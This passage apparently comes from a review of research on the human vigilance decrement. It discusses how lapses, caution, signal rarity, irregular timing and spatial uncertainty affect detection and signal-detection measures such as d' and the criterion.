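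Fraulini and colleagues objected that lures give the task three kinds of event, so an observer may need one cut-off to separate ordinary words from lures and another to separate lures from targets. They added that the ordinary words remained in the stream and, according to resource theory, would keep using up the capacity people need to reject a lure. They also noted that participants worked unsupervised, wherever they liked, and that the task depends on the meaning of words, whereas most of the evidence for lost sensitivity comes from tasks that depend on what people can see or hear.

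They also pointed out, correctly, that scarce false alarms distort estimates of both the criterion and d', so a low false-alarm rate cannot show that sensitivity stayed the same. But this does little to support the older evidence that sensitivity fell, because some of that evidence depends on the same scarce false alarms. Klein and Feltmate also describe simulations in which A', an alternative to d' that many vigilance researchers have used, fell when the observer only became more cautious. A corrected measure was much less prone to this error, but no correction can reveal a fall in false alarms if the observer made none to begin with.

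Lapses of attention can mislead researchers even when false alarms are common enough to count. If an observer with 95% hits and 1% false alarms stops taking in the display for a tenth of the time, hits fall to 85.5% and false alarms to 0.9%. Under the usual formulas, d' appears to fall from 4.0 to 3.4 and the criterion to rise from 0.34 to 0.65, although neither has changed while the observer is attending.

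One remedy is to ask for a response to every event, so that a missing response marks a possible lapse. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) asked people to label each image in a stream as "short" or "long". 90% of the images lasted 1,640 milliseconds and the rest lasted 2,040. Over time, participants detected fewer long images, raised fewer false alarms and left more images unanswered. The criterion rose, d' showed no reliable change, and the unanswered images did not account for the rise in the criterion. Responding constantly may have changed how people paid attention, so the result may not apply to someone who waits in silence for a rare alarm.

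### Reading the change from a psychometric curve

Psychometric curves are another way to tell these losses apart. The experimenter varies the strength of the events within one watch and draws one curve for the beginning and another for the end. For example, each event might be a pair of dots, and people must report any gap wider than a standard.

An observer who becomes more cautious needs a wider gap before reporting it, so the whole curve moves sideways and keeps its shape. An observer who becomes less sensitive judges every gap less precisely. Such a person misses more of the wide gaps and reports more of the narrow ones, and the curve becomes shallower. Lapses lower the ceiling. (Guesses made during lapses also raise the floor, since they produce some reports when the gap is very narrow.)

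Gyles and colleagues use a model that puts all of this into one equation:

P(report) = (1 − L) × Φ((x − k) / s) + L × g

Here x is the strength of the event and Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The cut-off k sets the response curve's horizontal position, and the noise in the observer's judgement, s, sets its steepness. L is the share of events that fall in a lapse, and g is the chance that the observer reports a signal during one. The hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to estimate these four unknowns, but a whole response curve provides more.

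McCarley and Yamani applied the method to 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021). Participants judged the gap between two dots for 20 minutes, and the analysis compared the first four minutes with the last four (McCarley and Yamani, *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement*, 2020). One person's data are too sparse for a reliable curve, so they used a statistical model that pools information across people. The curve moved sideways because people became more cautious, became shallower because they lost sensitivity, and lost some of its height because they lapsed more often.

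Later work has confirmed greater caution and more lapses much more consistently than a loss of sensitivity. The online replication, *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, gave decisive evidence of more lapses and strong evidence of greater caution, but only "anecdotal" evidence, the weakest grade, of lower sensitivity. *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023) found changes in guessing as well as in caution and lapses. *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered replication, attributed the largest part of the decline to caution and lapses.

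*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports a larger experiment, with 356 people, under conditions that should have favoured a loss of sensitivity. A new pair of dots appeared 40 times a minute in flickering visual noise. The data gave decisive evidence against a loss. A reanalysis of an earlier study also traced the apparent loss of sensitivity there to a badly specified model. This can easily happen when a model leaves out lapses or guesses, because it is likely to fit the resulting lower ceiling or higher floor with a shallower slope.

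McCarley and Yamani may have found a loss of sensitivity for another reason. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, fitted curves to data from 553 people who had done a different task, which included watching for an arrow slightly above or below its usual place. They found more caution and more lapses but no loss of sensitivity. They suggest that McCarley and Yamani's observers had to remember the standard gap, and that this memory became less exact with time while their eyesight did not get worse.

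In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman had people listen either for a tone buried in noise or for a slightly louder tone in a series of ordinary ones. Sensitivity fell only for the louder tone, which listeners had to compare with a remembered standard, and only when sounds came 30 times a minute rather than 15. This fits the suggestion that memory of the standard fades, in which case a reference mark on the display might prevent some of the decline.

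This evidence bears only indirectly on salience. Because these experiments mixed wide and narrow gaps in one watch, they can show which signals people miss more often as time passes, but not whether a long run of faint signals tires people faster than a long run of strong ones, as resource theory claims. Evidence that sensitivity stays steady counts against the theory, but people might still become cautious or lapse sooner when every signal is hard to see.

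### A monitoring task with numbers

Gyles and colleagues applied the method to a task in which eyesight hardly limited performance. They asked people to imagine being cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes, four three-digit numbers appeared, each representing the activity on one server. The numbers varied around 490 on normal screens and around 510 on the 20% of screens with malicious activity. The spread was wide (a standard deviation of 20), so people could learn little from a single number and had to judge the average of all four. The analysis included 180 people.

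Between the first four minutes and the last four, detections fell by about 1 percentage point and false alarms by slightly less, but neither change was clear. By the model's estimates, however, lapses rose from about 5% of screens to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "malicious" during a lapse. They also became slightly better at estimating the average. Assuming they used all four numbers, their d' while attending rose from about 1.51 to 1.56. Their cut-off did not change, perhaps because the instructions had told them that normal values usually lie below 500 and malicious ones above.

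The changes in lapses and guessing alone would have lowered detections by about 1.4 points, and the improvement in judgement alone would have raised them by about 1 point. Researchers can therefore find strong statistical evidence of more lapses in a watch where a supervisor would notice nothing wrong. Gyles and colleagues warn that their model tends to underestimate changes in the lapse rate, so the true increase may have been larger.

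The estimate of guessing raises doubt about what the model counts as a lapse. Early in the watch, people apparently reported malicious activity in 70% of their lapses, which seems unlikely if they had stopped looking. Some of these "lapses" may have been hasty key presses or mistakes.

Participants rated the mental effort at about 80 out of 100, so a task can feel very demanding for 12 minutes without much decline in detection. The false alarm rate was about 30%, so the floor effect cannot explain the result. But signals were common. In another numerical task, where at most 2% of events were signals, detections fell by roughly 35 points between the first six minutes and the next six. Gyles and colleagues mention the rarity of signals as one possible reason for the difference, though the two tasks also required different arithmetic.

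### Where the dispute stands

In 2009, MacLean, Aichele and colleagues stated without qualification in *Interactions between Endogenous and Exogenous Attention during Vigilance* that the decline appears as a loss of sensitivity when targets are hard to perceive. Reviewers are now more guarded. Hemmerich and colleagues note that studies after McCarley and Yamani's have found only caution and lapses to be robust contributors. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects, lapses and guesses can create a false loss of sensitivity, but they consider it unwarranted to rule out real losses in every kind of watch. They expect several causes to act together, in proportions that vary by task, and want researchers to repeat the older comparisons between tasks with methods that avoid these errors.

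A measured loss of sensitivity may also have causes other than depleted mental resources. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task in which d' fell by about 1.1 standard deviations in people who worked without feedback, but by only 0.4 in people who were regularly told how they were doing. Feedback does not make a signal easier to see, but it may have kept people attending or persuaded them to make an effort they were still capable of. Either explanation would be a problem for the idea that demanding monitoring simply uses up a fixed supply of mental resources.

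Helton and Warm's experiment remains good evidence that performance can decline faster when signals are faint, but their explanation is much less secure than it looked in 2008. To test it, researchers could have one group watch for mostly faint signals and another for mostly strong ones, with a few signals of every strength in both. They could then plot detection against signal strength at the beginning and end of the task and compare the curves. If resource theory is right, the slope should flatten more in the group that watched for mostly faint signals.

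## Not knowing when a signal will come

An observer who knows roughly when the next signal is due can prepare for it. Experimenters have increased temporal uncertainty by making signals rarer and the gaps between them irregular, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists both methods under the same heading. Experimenters have also made the timing of neutral events irregular, which leaves observers unsure when to look. These changes have different effects, so it helps to consider them separately.

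### Rare signals and irregular signals

Consider two invented half-hour watches with six signals each:

| | Signals at (minutes) | Gaps (minutes) | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Irregular | 1, 12, 14, 22, 25, 30 | 1, 11, 2, 8, 3, 5 | 5 |

Signals are equally rare in both watches, but an observer can predict the next signal only in the regular one. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between signals divided by their mean, measures how irregular the gaps are separately from how rare the signals are. It is 0 for the regular watch and 0.7 for the irregular one. Doubling every gap would make signals half as frequent in both watches without changing either value.

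Neutral events are timed separately from signals. In Mackworth's Clock Test, the ordinary steps came exactly once a second, while the double steps came at irregular intervals. In *Effects of stimulus-response uncertainty on watchkeeping performance and choice reactions*, Kulp and Alluisi (1967) used a signal schedule they describe as essentially the same as Mackworth's, with a mean interval of 150 seconds and a coefficient of variation of 1.00.

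Rarity can also mean either few signals per hour or a small share of signals among all events. If signals stay at 24 an hour, raising the event rate from 5 to 30 a minute cuts their share from 8% to 1.3%. The smaller share does not fully explain why people do worse at fast event rates. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, they still do worse when experimenters add enough signals to keep the share constant.

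### How rarity slows responses

People detect more signals, and detect them faster, when signals are more frequent. To quantify this relationship, Smith, Warm and Alluisi (1966) had observers watch blinking lights for an hour and report any pause in the alternation. Signals came 6, 24 or 96 times an hour in one experiment, and 6, 12, 24, 48 or 96 times in another. Response time rose linearly with uncertainty, measured in bits. *Vigilance and Target Detection* and Kulp and Alluisi both cite this result.

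The uncertainty here is the "surprisal" of a signal, log₂(1/p), where p is the chance of a signal in any one short interval. With one-second intervals, 6 signals an hour gives p = 1/600 and a surprisal of 9.2 bits, while 96 an hour gives 5.2 bits. Doubling the signal rate removes one bit. A different interval length would shift the line sideways but not change its slope.

A straight line in bits means that each doubling of the signal rate shortens response time by the same amount. Going from 6 signals an hour to 12 should speed up responses as much as going from 48 to 96. Smith and colleagues also varied how regular the gaps between signals were, but they calculated the uncertainty in bits from signal frequency alone, so the straight line is evidence about the effect of how often signals came, not how regularly.

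Kulp and Alluisi asked 192 soldiers to press a key matching a numbered light that flashed for a twentieth of a second. Half kept watch for an hour on the irregular schedule described above, with no warning before a flash. The others worked for about ten minutes, with roughly four flashes a minute and a buzzer two seconds before each one. The warned soldiers missed no flashes. The unwarned soldiers responded more slowly and missed between 2 and 12% of the flashes, depending on the number of lights and the arrangement of the keys. Kulp and Alluisi attribute the slower responses to temporal uncertainty, though the longer session and rarer flashes may also have made the soldiers less attentive.

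People's expectations about how often signals will occur can persist after the frequency changes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites five studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who had trained with rare ones, whether the test signals were frequent or rare.

### Expectancy

The rarity of signals affects how likely one seems in general, but when the gaps between signals are regular, an observer can also predict when a particular one will come. The psychologist C. H. Baker proposed in 1963 that observers roughly average the gaps they have experienced to estimate when the next signal is due, and become readier to detect it as that time approaches.

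Suppose signals come every five minutes and an observer can judge that interval to within half a minute. The observer then needs to be fully ready for only one minute in five. If the gaps are irregular, the observer has to stay ready for much longer. In the extreme case, a signal is equally likely in every second however long ago the last one came, so keeping track of the time doesn't help.

Most irregular schedules are less extreme than this, and observers who know them can still use the time since the last signal to judge how likely the next one is. If many gaps are very short, for example, the best time to pay attention is just after a signal. Expectancy therefore depends on the pattern of gaps as well as their average length.

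### Baker's finding and a test of it

In two experiments published in 1959, Baker found a vigilance decrement when the gaps between signals varied widely, but none when they varied less. Adams found this hard to explain, and he and Boulter saw three reasons to doubt it. Related studies had not fully confirmed the result. Baker had given people no practice, so they could not learn the gaps before the watch began. His signals were also brief, and people missed some, so the gaps they experienced were not always the ones he had set.

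Boulter and Adams (1963) addressed all three doubts in one experiment. Sixty people each watched a single blank display box for three hours and pressed a button when the number 20 appeared. It stayed on for five seconds, to make misses rare. Everyone had completed a practice session on an earlier day. Each 45-minute period contained 12 signals with a mean gap of 220 seconds, and groups of 20 people differed only in how much the gaps varied:

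| Group | Gaps in each 45 minutes (seconds) | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | twelve of 220 | 0 |
| Medium uncertainty | two of 120, six of 220, four of 270 | 0.23 |
| High uncertainty | 15, 15, 30, 30, 30, 60, 120, 120, 300, 420, 600, 900 | 1.24 |

Responses became slower over the three hours, by about the same amount in every group, and average speed did not differ significantly between the groups. But observers' readiness seemed to follow the gaps they had experienced, since no single curve of expectancy against time fitted all the groups. The high-uncertainty schedule shows why one curve might fail. Half of its gaps lasted a minute or less, but once two minutes had passed without a signal, none could come for another three minutes.

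The practice session might explain why Baker found a difference in the decline and Boulter and Adams did not. Without practice, people with regular gaps learn when to expect signals during the watch, and this can cancel out their decline. People with irregular gaps have less to learn, so their decline is still visible. Practice would remove most of this difference. But people with regular gaps did not respond faster than the other groups from the start, as they should have if they had learned the gaps beforehand and found them useful.

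The five-second signals are a more convincing explanation. A number that appears on a blank box straight ahead, and stays there, is easy to notice without preparation. Brief signals can also distort expectations. Someone who misses a signal experiences one long gap instead of two shorter ones, and may expect the next signal too late and miss it too. In a regular series, a gap of exactly twice the usual length might reveal the mistake, but in an irregular series a long gap looks normal. Irregular gaps could therefore cause a growing number of misses when signals are brief, but not when they stay on until the observer notices them.

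With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the rate of decline. Averages over 45 minutes would also have hidden any difference that developed and levelled off in the first half-hour, when most of the decline usually happens. The experiment is good evidence against a large effect of irregular gaps on slow changes in response time, but it did not repeat Baker's conditions closely enough to show that he was wrong.

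### When regular gaps help

Other experimenters have found a benefit from regular gaps between signals. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in a 1974 experiment by Warm and colleagues, people detected regular signals faster and more accurately than irregular ones, and that the benefit depends on the event rate. Adams and Boulter also found that people responded more slowly when the gaps were irregular, in an experiment that varied where signals appeared as well as when.

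Davies and Tune suggested in 1969 that regular timing might help only when signals are hard to see. *Effects of Signal Regularity and Salience on Vigilance Performance and Cerebral Hemovelocity* (Hollander, Warm and colleagues, 2002) tested this with 64 students, who watched a simulated air-traffic display for 40 minutes. Every two seconds, a new picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, with two lines representing aircraft near a city. Students reported any pair on a collision course. These signals came either every 30 seconds or at gaps of 12 to 60 seconds that also averaged 30. The contrast between the aircraft and the background was 98% for some students and 2% for others.

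Regular timing raised sensitivity (d') by a large amount for the faint aircraft but did not raise it for the clear ones. The test statistics for contrast, regularity and their interaction were nearly identical, which in an experiment with equal groups means that one group differed from the rest. That group, the students who watched faint aircraft at irregular gaps, had the lowest d'. Students who watched faint aircraft at regular gaps did about as well as those who watched clear ones.

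Hollander and colleagues concluded that regular timing improves perception and does not affect the decision to report, because it changed d' and had no significant effect on the criterion (c). That does not follow. An observer who knows when a signal is due can accept weak evidence at that moment and demand strong evidence the rest of the time. Suppose the true d' is always 2, and the cut-off is measured in standard deviations above the average evidence from neutral events:

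| | Hits | False alarms | Calculated d' | Calculated c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off always at 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Cut-off at 1 when a signal is due, at 3 otherwise | 84% | 0.13% | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The calculated d' doubles and c stays the same, although the observer sees no better and has changed only the cut-off. Real observers cannot time signals this precisely, so the effect would be smaller. But the same process would explain why regular timing helped only with faint aircraft, since moving the cut-off makes little difference when an aircraft is easy to see.

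The students' brains did seem to respond to the timing. Hollander and colleagues used ultrasound to measure blood flow, which rises when a part of the brain works harder. Blood flow on the right side was higher with regular signals than with irregular ones. They had predicted this because people need to remember when earlier signals came to form an expectation. They had right-side measurements from only eight people for each combination of contrast and timing, so the result needs repeating.

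People can also pick up much subtler patterns than a signal every 30 seconds. In *Signal Regularity and the Mindlessness Model of Vigilance*, Helton, Hollander and colleagues (2005) found that observers used slight regularities in the timing of signals to form expectations. This improved performance when people pressed a key for each rare signal, but worsened it when they pressed for every neutral event and had to hold back for signals. The researchers took this as evidence against the mindlessness theory, since people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to learn when signals tend to come.

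It is less clear why expectations did harm in the second task. Getting ready for a signal may include getting ready to move, which would help someone who has to press a key and hinder someone who has to keep still. If so, part of the benefit of expectations in ordinary monitoring tasks may come from being ready to move rather than from perceiving the signal better.

### Irregular neutral events

In most vigilance experiments, the neutral events come at fixed intervals, such as every 12 seconds (5 a minute) or every 2 seconds (30 a minute). Observers cannot tell which event will be a signal, but they know when each event will come and can rest in between. On the air-traffic display described above, the aircraft were visible for only 0.3 of every 2 seconds, so an observer with perfect timing could have looked away 85% of the time.

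When neutral events come at irregular intervals, observers lose these rests, because anyone who relaxes may miss an event. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in two 1987 studies by Scerbo and others, people performed worse with irregular neutral events than with neutral events at fixed intervals. In *Event Asynchrony And Task Demands In Sustained Attention*, Scerbo, Warm and colleagues (1987) found that irregular timing lowered sensitivity only when people had to rely on memory. They showed people pairs of vertical lines. Some people looked for pairs in which one line was longer than the other, which they could judge from the pair alone. Others looked for pairs in which both lines were longer than usual, which meant comparing them with a remembered length.

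Scerbo and colleagues argued that comparing lines with a remembered length takes more mental capacity, leaving less for continuous watching. Looking away when events appeared would not by itself explain the result, because it should have impaired both groups. Their measure of sensitivity, A', can fall when observers only become more cautious, so the result is weaker evidence of a loss of sensitivity than it appears. Irregular timing might also have disturbed people's memory of the usual length without using general capacity.

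### Level and decline

Rare signals, irregular gaps between signals and irregular timing of neutral events can all lower overall performance. The evidence is strongest for rare signals. Irregular gaps do the most harm when signals are faint, while irregular timing of neutral events does the most harm when people must compare what they see with a remembered standard.

The rarity of signals has a less consistent effect on the decline. Experimenters have usually found a smaller decline when signals are more frequent, but Colquhoun and Baddeley (1964) found that signal frequency mainly affected the average level of performance, and that much of the effect depended on what training had led people to expect. In Adams's air-defence task, 24 people watched six moving aircraft symbols in two sessions, with signals about once a minute in one and once every five minutes in the other. The rate had no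 significant effect on response time or on how much it increased over time. Adams suggests that the moving symbols may already have been stimulating enough to keep people alert.

There is little evidence of a steeper decline when neutral events are irregular, and sensitivity can fall during a watch whether they are regular or not.

Irregular gaps between signals probably steepen the decline in some tasks. In Hollander and colleagues' experiment, d' fell further when gaps were irregular, which agrees with Baker's result. This extra decline was not clearly limited to faint aircraft. Contrast affected the level of d' but had no significant effect on how fast it fell, which is slight evidence against the idea that faint signals speed the decline. Baker and Hollander used signals that soon vanished, while Boulter and Adams, who found no extra decline, used signals that stayed for five seconds.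 Irregular timing is therefore a greater concern for someone listening for a single short sound than for someone watching for a warning that stays on the screen.

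## Not knowing where a signal will appear

Spatial uncertainty, the unpredictability of where the next signal will appear, can harm detection in two ways. First, the observer may be looking elsewhere when the signal appears. Second, having more possible locations creates more chances to mistake a neutral event for a signal, so even an observer who sees every location equally well needs stronger evidence before reporting one. Moving the displays closer together helps with the first problem but not the second, because the number of possible locations stays the same.

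### Looking in the wrong place

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. If a signal is equally likely to appear in any of n places and is too small to notice in peripheral vision, an observer who stares at one place has a 1 in n chance of looking at the right one. If the signal appears elsewhere, the observer will probably miss it if it is brief and find it late if it lasts.

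Observers can miss a signal even when they look straight at it. Bahri (1990), in *Orienting of Attention and Vigilance*, cites a 1964 study by Mackworth, Kaplan and Metlay in which observers were as likely to miss such a signal as to detect it. People can also attend to a place without moving their eyes towards it. A record of where an operator looked is therefore only a rough guide to what the operator was attending to.

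### More places to raise a false alarm

Suppose an observer watches one known location, has a d' of 3, and allows false alarms on 1% of events. The cut-off is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average evidence from a neutral event, and the observer detects about 75% of signals on the psychometric curve described earlier.

Now suppose there are ten locations, each of which shows something at every event, and the observer reports a signal if any of them exceeds the cut-off. If the cut-off stays at 2.33, the false-alarm rate rises to 9.6% because there are ten chances for a mistake. To bring it back to 1%, the observer must raise the cut-off to 3.09, so that each location causes a false alarm on only about 0.1% of events. That cut-off is slightly above the average evidence from a real signal, so the signal's own location triggers a report only 46% of the time. Occasionally one of the other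 nine locations exceeds the cut-off by chance during the same event, which brings the hit rate to 47%.

For n locations, the formulas are:

k = z(0.99^(1/n))

hit rate = 1 − Φ(k − d') × 0.99^((n − 1)/n)

Here k is the cut-off and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. The last column of the table gives the d' that an experimenter would calculate from the overall hits and false alarms.

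| Locations | Cut-off | Signals detected | Calculated d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 75% | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 67% | 2.76 |
| 5 | 2.88 | 55% | 2.46 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 47% | 2.25 |
| 100 | 3.72 | 24% | 1.63 |

The calculated d' falls only because the observer has to guard against more false alarms, and the observer still sees each location as well as before. An experimenter who found a d' of 3 with one location and 2.25 with ten might wrongly conclude that people perceive signals less clearly when they have to spread their attention.

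These figures are for an observer who takes in all the locations fully at every event, uses the same cut-off for each, and never faces two signals at once. The evidence is assumed to follow bell curves of equal width, with chance variation at each location independent of the others. If the locations share some of that variation, as when a whole screen flickers, false alarms at different locations tend to coincide and the cut-off need not rise so far. An observer who could not keep the ten locations apart, and added up the evidence from all of them, would do far worse. The effective d' would be 3/√10, or 0.95, and the observer would detect only about 8% of signals at the same false-alarm rate.

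How much spatial uncertainty lowers the hit rate also depends on how strong the signals are. With a d' of 5, going from one possible location to ten lowers it only from 99.6% to 97%. Uncertainty has this effect only if the other locations contain something the observer could mistake for a signal, so adding nine blank panels doesn't lower the hit rate, however long they take to check.

*Distinct mechanisms subserve location- and object-based visual attention* measures the effect of uncertainty about location as the extra contrast people need to see a target. Tripling the number of possible locations should raise this contrast threshold by 2.5 decibels, or about a third more contrast on the usual scale. The measured threshold was 2.2 decibels higher when a cue pointed to the wrong location than when it pointed to the right one. The agreement is encouraging, but a wrong cue may also raise the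 threshold by drawing attention away from the target.

### Adams and Boulter's three boxes

Adams and Boulter compared uncertainty about place with uncertainty about time in a single experiment, which Adams summarizes in the same report as the air-defence research. Each observer faced a curved track holding three small display boxes, one straight ahead and one 72 degrees to each side, and had to turn their head to scan the full 144 degrees. As in Boulter and Adams's test of irregular timing, the observer pressed a button when the number 20 appeared, and the number stayed on for five seconds.

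Four groups of 20 people watched for two and a half hours, after a practice session on an earlier day. Every half-hour contained nine signals, three at each box. For two groups the signals appeared in a fixed order, from left to right and then back, and for the other two the order was random. Within each pair, one group had a signal every 195 seconds, and the other had gaps of 15 to 438 seconds, with the same average and a coefficient of variation of 0.71.

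People responded fastest when they could predict both time and place. Irregular timing slowed them somewhat, but random places slowed them much more, and the group that could predict neither was the slowest. All four groups watched the same three boxes, so the number of displays cannot explain the difference. People who do not know which box comes next cannot turn to it in advance, so they will often be facing the wrong one, and Adams attributes their longer response times to the turn that follows. Response times also differed reliably between boxes only when the order was random, which is consistent with people sometimes facing the wrong way. Difficulty in deciding whether a signal was present probably contributed little, since 20 was the only number the boxes showed and people could hardly mistake anything else for it.

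Milosevic (1974), in *Effect of time and space uncertainty on a vigilance task*, notes that Norman Mackworth also found in 1950 that spatial uncertainty had a larger effect than temporal uncertainty. But which effect is larger depends on how much of each kind of uncertainty an experimenter uses, and there is no natural way to equate 1.6 bits of uncertainty about place with a given irregularity in time. Adams and Boulter spread the boxes widely to force people to turn their heads. If the three boxes had been side by side, random signal locations might have slowed people less than irregular timing did.

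People did not clearly slow down more during the watch when signals appeared in random places. In separate tests for each group, only one became significantly slower, and it appears to have been the group with irregular timing and predictable places. Milosevic, citing Adams and Boulter's 1964 journal version, agrees that they found a decline only with temporal uncertainty. The abstract of Adams's report gives the opposite impression, that temporal uncertainty did not affect the decline but spatial uncertainty appeared to in some circumstances. Neither statement is well supported, because a significant decline in one group and no significant decline in another does not show that the two groups declined at different rates, especially with 20 people in each. Across the research programme, average response times almost always rose by less than a second during a watch.

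### Five lights in view at once

Milosevic's own experiment comes closer to the ten-location calculation, because observers could see every light without looking around. The display had one light in the centre of a square and four at its corners, about seven degrees from the centre. The lights flashed together for 0.8 seconds, with roughly three seconds between flashes, and observers had to report any flash that was slightly brighter than usual. Twelve students watched only the central light, and another twelve watched all five. Each watch lasted an hour and contained 30 signals.

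Students who watched one light detected more signals and had a higher d' than those who watched five. Looking in the wrong place probably doesn't explain the difference, since the five-light group detected signals at the corners about as often as signals in the centre. Milosevic suggests that they may have kept their eyes on the centre and monitored all the lights from there. If so, their lower d' matches what the calculation predicts for people who see every light equally well. Spreading their attention over the whole square could also have lowered d', and with only twelve people in each group, some of the gap may reflect differences between the students.

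Sensitivity did not fall consistently over the hour with either display. False alarms became less frequent, and observers grew more cautious in all four combinations of place and timing except the one in which both were unpredictable. So the five lights lowered detection throughout the hour but did not make it decline faster.

### When some places are more likely than others

On real displays, signals are usually more likely in some places than in others, and observers take advantage of this. Nicely and Miller reported in 1957 that attention drifts towards the places where signals are most likely. Milosevic found no such drift, but each of the five lights showed six signals an hour, so observers had no reason to favour any of them.

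Favouring a likely place can be sensible even if it has no effect on how well people see. Take the ten locations from the calculation above and suppose that one of them receives half of all signals. The best policy is to accept weaker evidence there and demand stronger evidence elsewhere:

| | Cut-off | Signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| Likely location (half of all signals) | 2.55 | 68% |
| Each of the other nine | 3.28 | 40% |
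| Average over all signals | | 54% |

The overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. This observer detects more signals in total than one who treats the ten locations alike (54% against 47%), but fewer at the unlikely locations. That would be a worse result if the rare signals at unlikely locations mattered most. A supervisor who saw only the total would not notice the lower detection rate at those locations.

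Adams describes a related bias on the air-defence display, where six aircraft symbols drifted slowly across the screen. People took longer to notice a change in a symbol far from the others, and this delay grew during the watch. Adams suggests that they were watching the part of the screen where a signal was most likely, since a cluster of five symbols produces more signals than a single one. A cluster is also easier to take in at one glance, so the finding does not show that people had learned where signals were more likely. People watching the three equally spaced boxes showed no growing bias towards any one of them.

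### Whether knowing the place sharpens perception

The calculation assumes that people see each place equally well whether or not they know where the signal will be. Researchers test this with spatial cues, which mark the target's probable location a fraction of a second before the target appears. *Attentional Mechanisms in Simple Visual Detection* (Liu, Wolfgang and Smith, 2009) distinguishes two ways a cue could help. In signal enhancement, attention strengthens the target relative to the noise at the cued place. In uncertainty reduction, the cue lets the observer ignore misleading evidence from other places but doesn't make the target look any clearer.

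*Visual Attention Modulates Signal Detectability* (Hawkins, Hillyard and colleagues, 1990) reports three experiments designed to keep uncertainty about the signal's location from affecting people's decisions, and to test whether cues still helped. People looked at the centre of a screen with four boxes around it. After a cue, a dot flashed in one box on half of the trials, usually for 17 or 33 milliseconds. Visual clutter then covered the centre of every box for half a second. An arrow then pointed to one box, and people said whether a dot had appeared there. Because the arrow told them which box to judge, evidence from the other three should no longer have mattered.

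When the cue singled out one box, the arrow pointed to the same box 76% of the time. On other trials the cue marked all four boxes, so it gave no information about location. In the first experiment, the cue was a brightening of the box itself. In the other two, a pair of small squares near the centre of the screen pointed towards the box. The table gives the average d'.

| | Correct cue | All boxes cued | Wrong cue |
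|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, near boxes, longer flash | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.33 |
| Experiment 1, near boxes, shorter flash | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| Experiment 1, far boxes, longer flash | 1.49 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Experiment 1, far boxes, shorter flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Experiment 2, longer flash | 1.88 | 1.72 | 1.31 |
| Experiment 2, shorter flash | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Experiment 3 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

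In every row, d' was higher after a correct cue than after a wrong one. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that attention changes the quality of the sensory information, and does not just make people more willing to report a target at the cued place. Eye movements do not explain the result, since electrodes in the third experiment recorded almost no movement towards the cued box. The box that people had to judge had a 50% chance of containing a dot whatever the cue, so they had little reason to lower their cut-off after a correct cue. They seemed to lower it in the first experiment, perhaps because they mistook the brightening of the box for the dot, but they did not do so reliably in the other two.

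An observer who does not know where a signal will appear resembles the people cued to all four boxes (the middle column), not those given a wrong cue. The gap between a correct cue and a cue to all four boxes is much smaller. The first experiment found no reliable benefit from a correct cue, and in the others d' rose by 0.10 to 0.24. That benefit reached significance only after Hawkins and colleagues pooled the ten people who had seen the harder targets in the second and third experiments. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a wrong cue impairs perception than that ordinary uncertainty does.

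Even a real improvement in d' does not necessarily mean that the dot looked clearer. The arrow appeared half a second after the dot, so people had to remember what they had seen in four boxes while clutter covered them. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a cue might determine which box people process first, before the clutter erases the rest. They also cite evidence for a sensory effect, from recordings in which visual areas of the brain responded more strongly to targets at cued places within 80 to 100 milliseconds.

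Gould, Wolfgang and Smith (2007), in *Spatial uncertainty explains exogenous and endogenous attentional cuing effects*, used displays without clutter and reached a different conclusion. Their observers judged the orientation of faint striped patches, and on some trials small markers showed exactly where the patch was. Attentional cues raised sensitivity considerably when there were no markers, but had little or no consistent effect when there were. If attention made the stripes clearer, the cues should have helped in both cases. Gould and colleagues concluded that when nothing covers the target afterwards, cues help practised observers mainly by reducing uncertainty about where it is.

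The clutter, or mask, may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues note that when observers are fairly sure where the target will appear, cues usually help only if a mask follows it. A mask leaves less time to process the target, so it helps to attend to the right place at once. Without a mask, the observer has time to process the target anyway.

But masks can also add uncertainty. *The Role of Stimulus Uncertainty and Curiosity in Attention Control* describes an experiment by Shiu and Pashler in which people identified a digit in one of four places. A cue helped when masks appeared in all four places but not when a single mask covered the digit. Shiu and Pashler argued that people confused the extra masks with the target, and that the cue helped them disregard the other three places. Hawkins and colleagues also masked all four boxes. Their arrow should have prevented this confusion,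 but only if people could remember which box each faint impression came from.

Other researchers combine the two mechanisms. *Visual attention in spatial cueing and visual search*, for example, includes both attention and uncertainty in one model of the observer. *Using spatial uncertainty to manipulate the size of the attention focus* traces another account, the "zoom lens", to Eriksen and a colleague. In this account, people who do not know where to attend widen the area they attend to and process everything inside it less efficiently. Brain imaging has found that activity spreads more widely in the cortex when the location is uncertain. This supports the widening but does not by itself show that people see less well.

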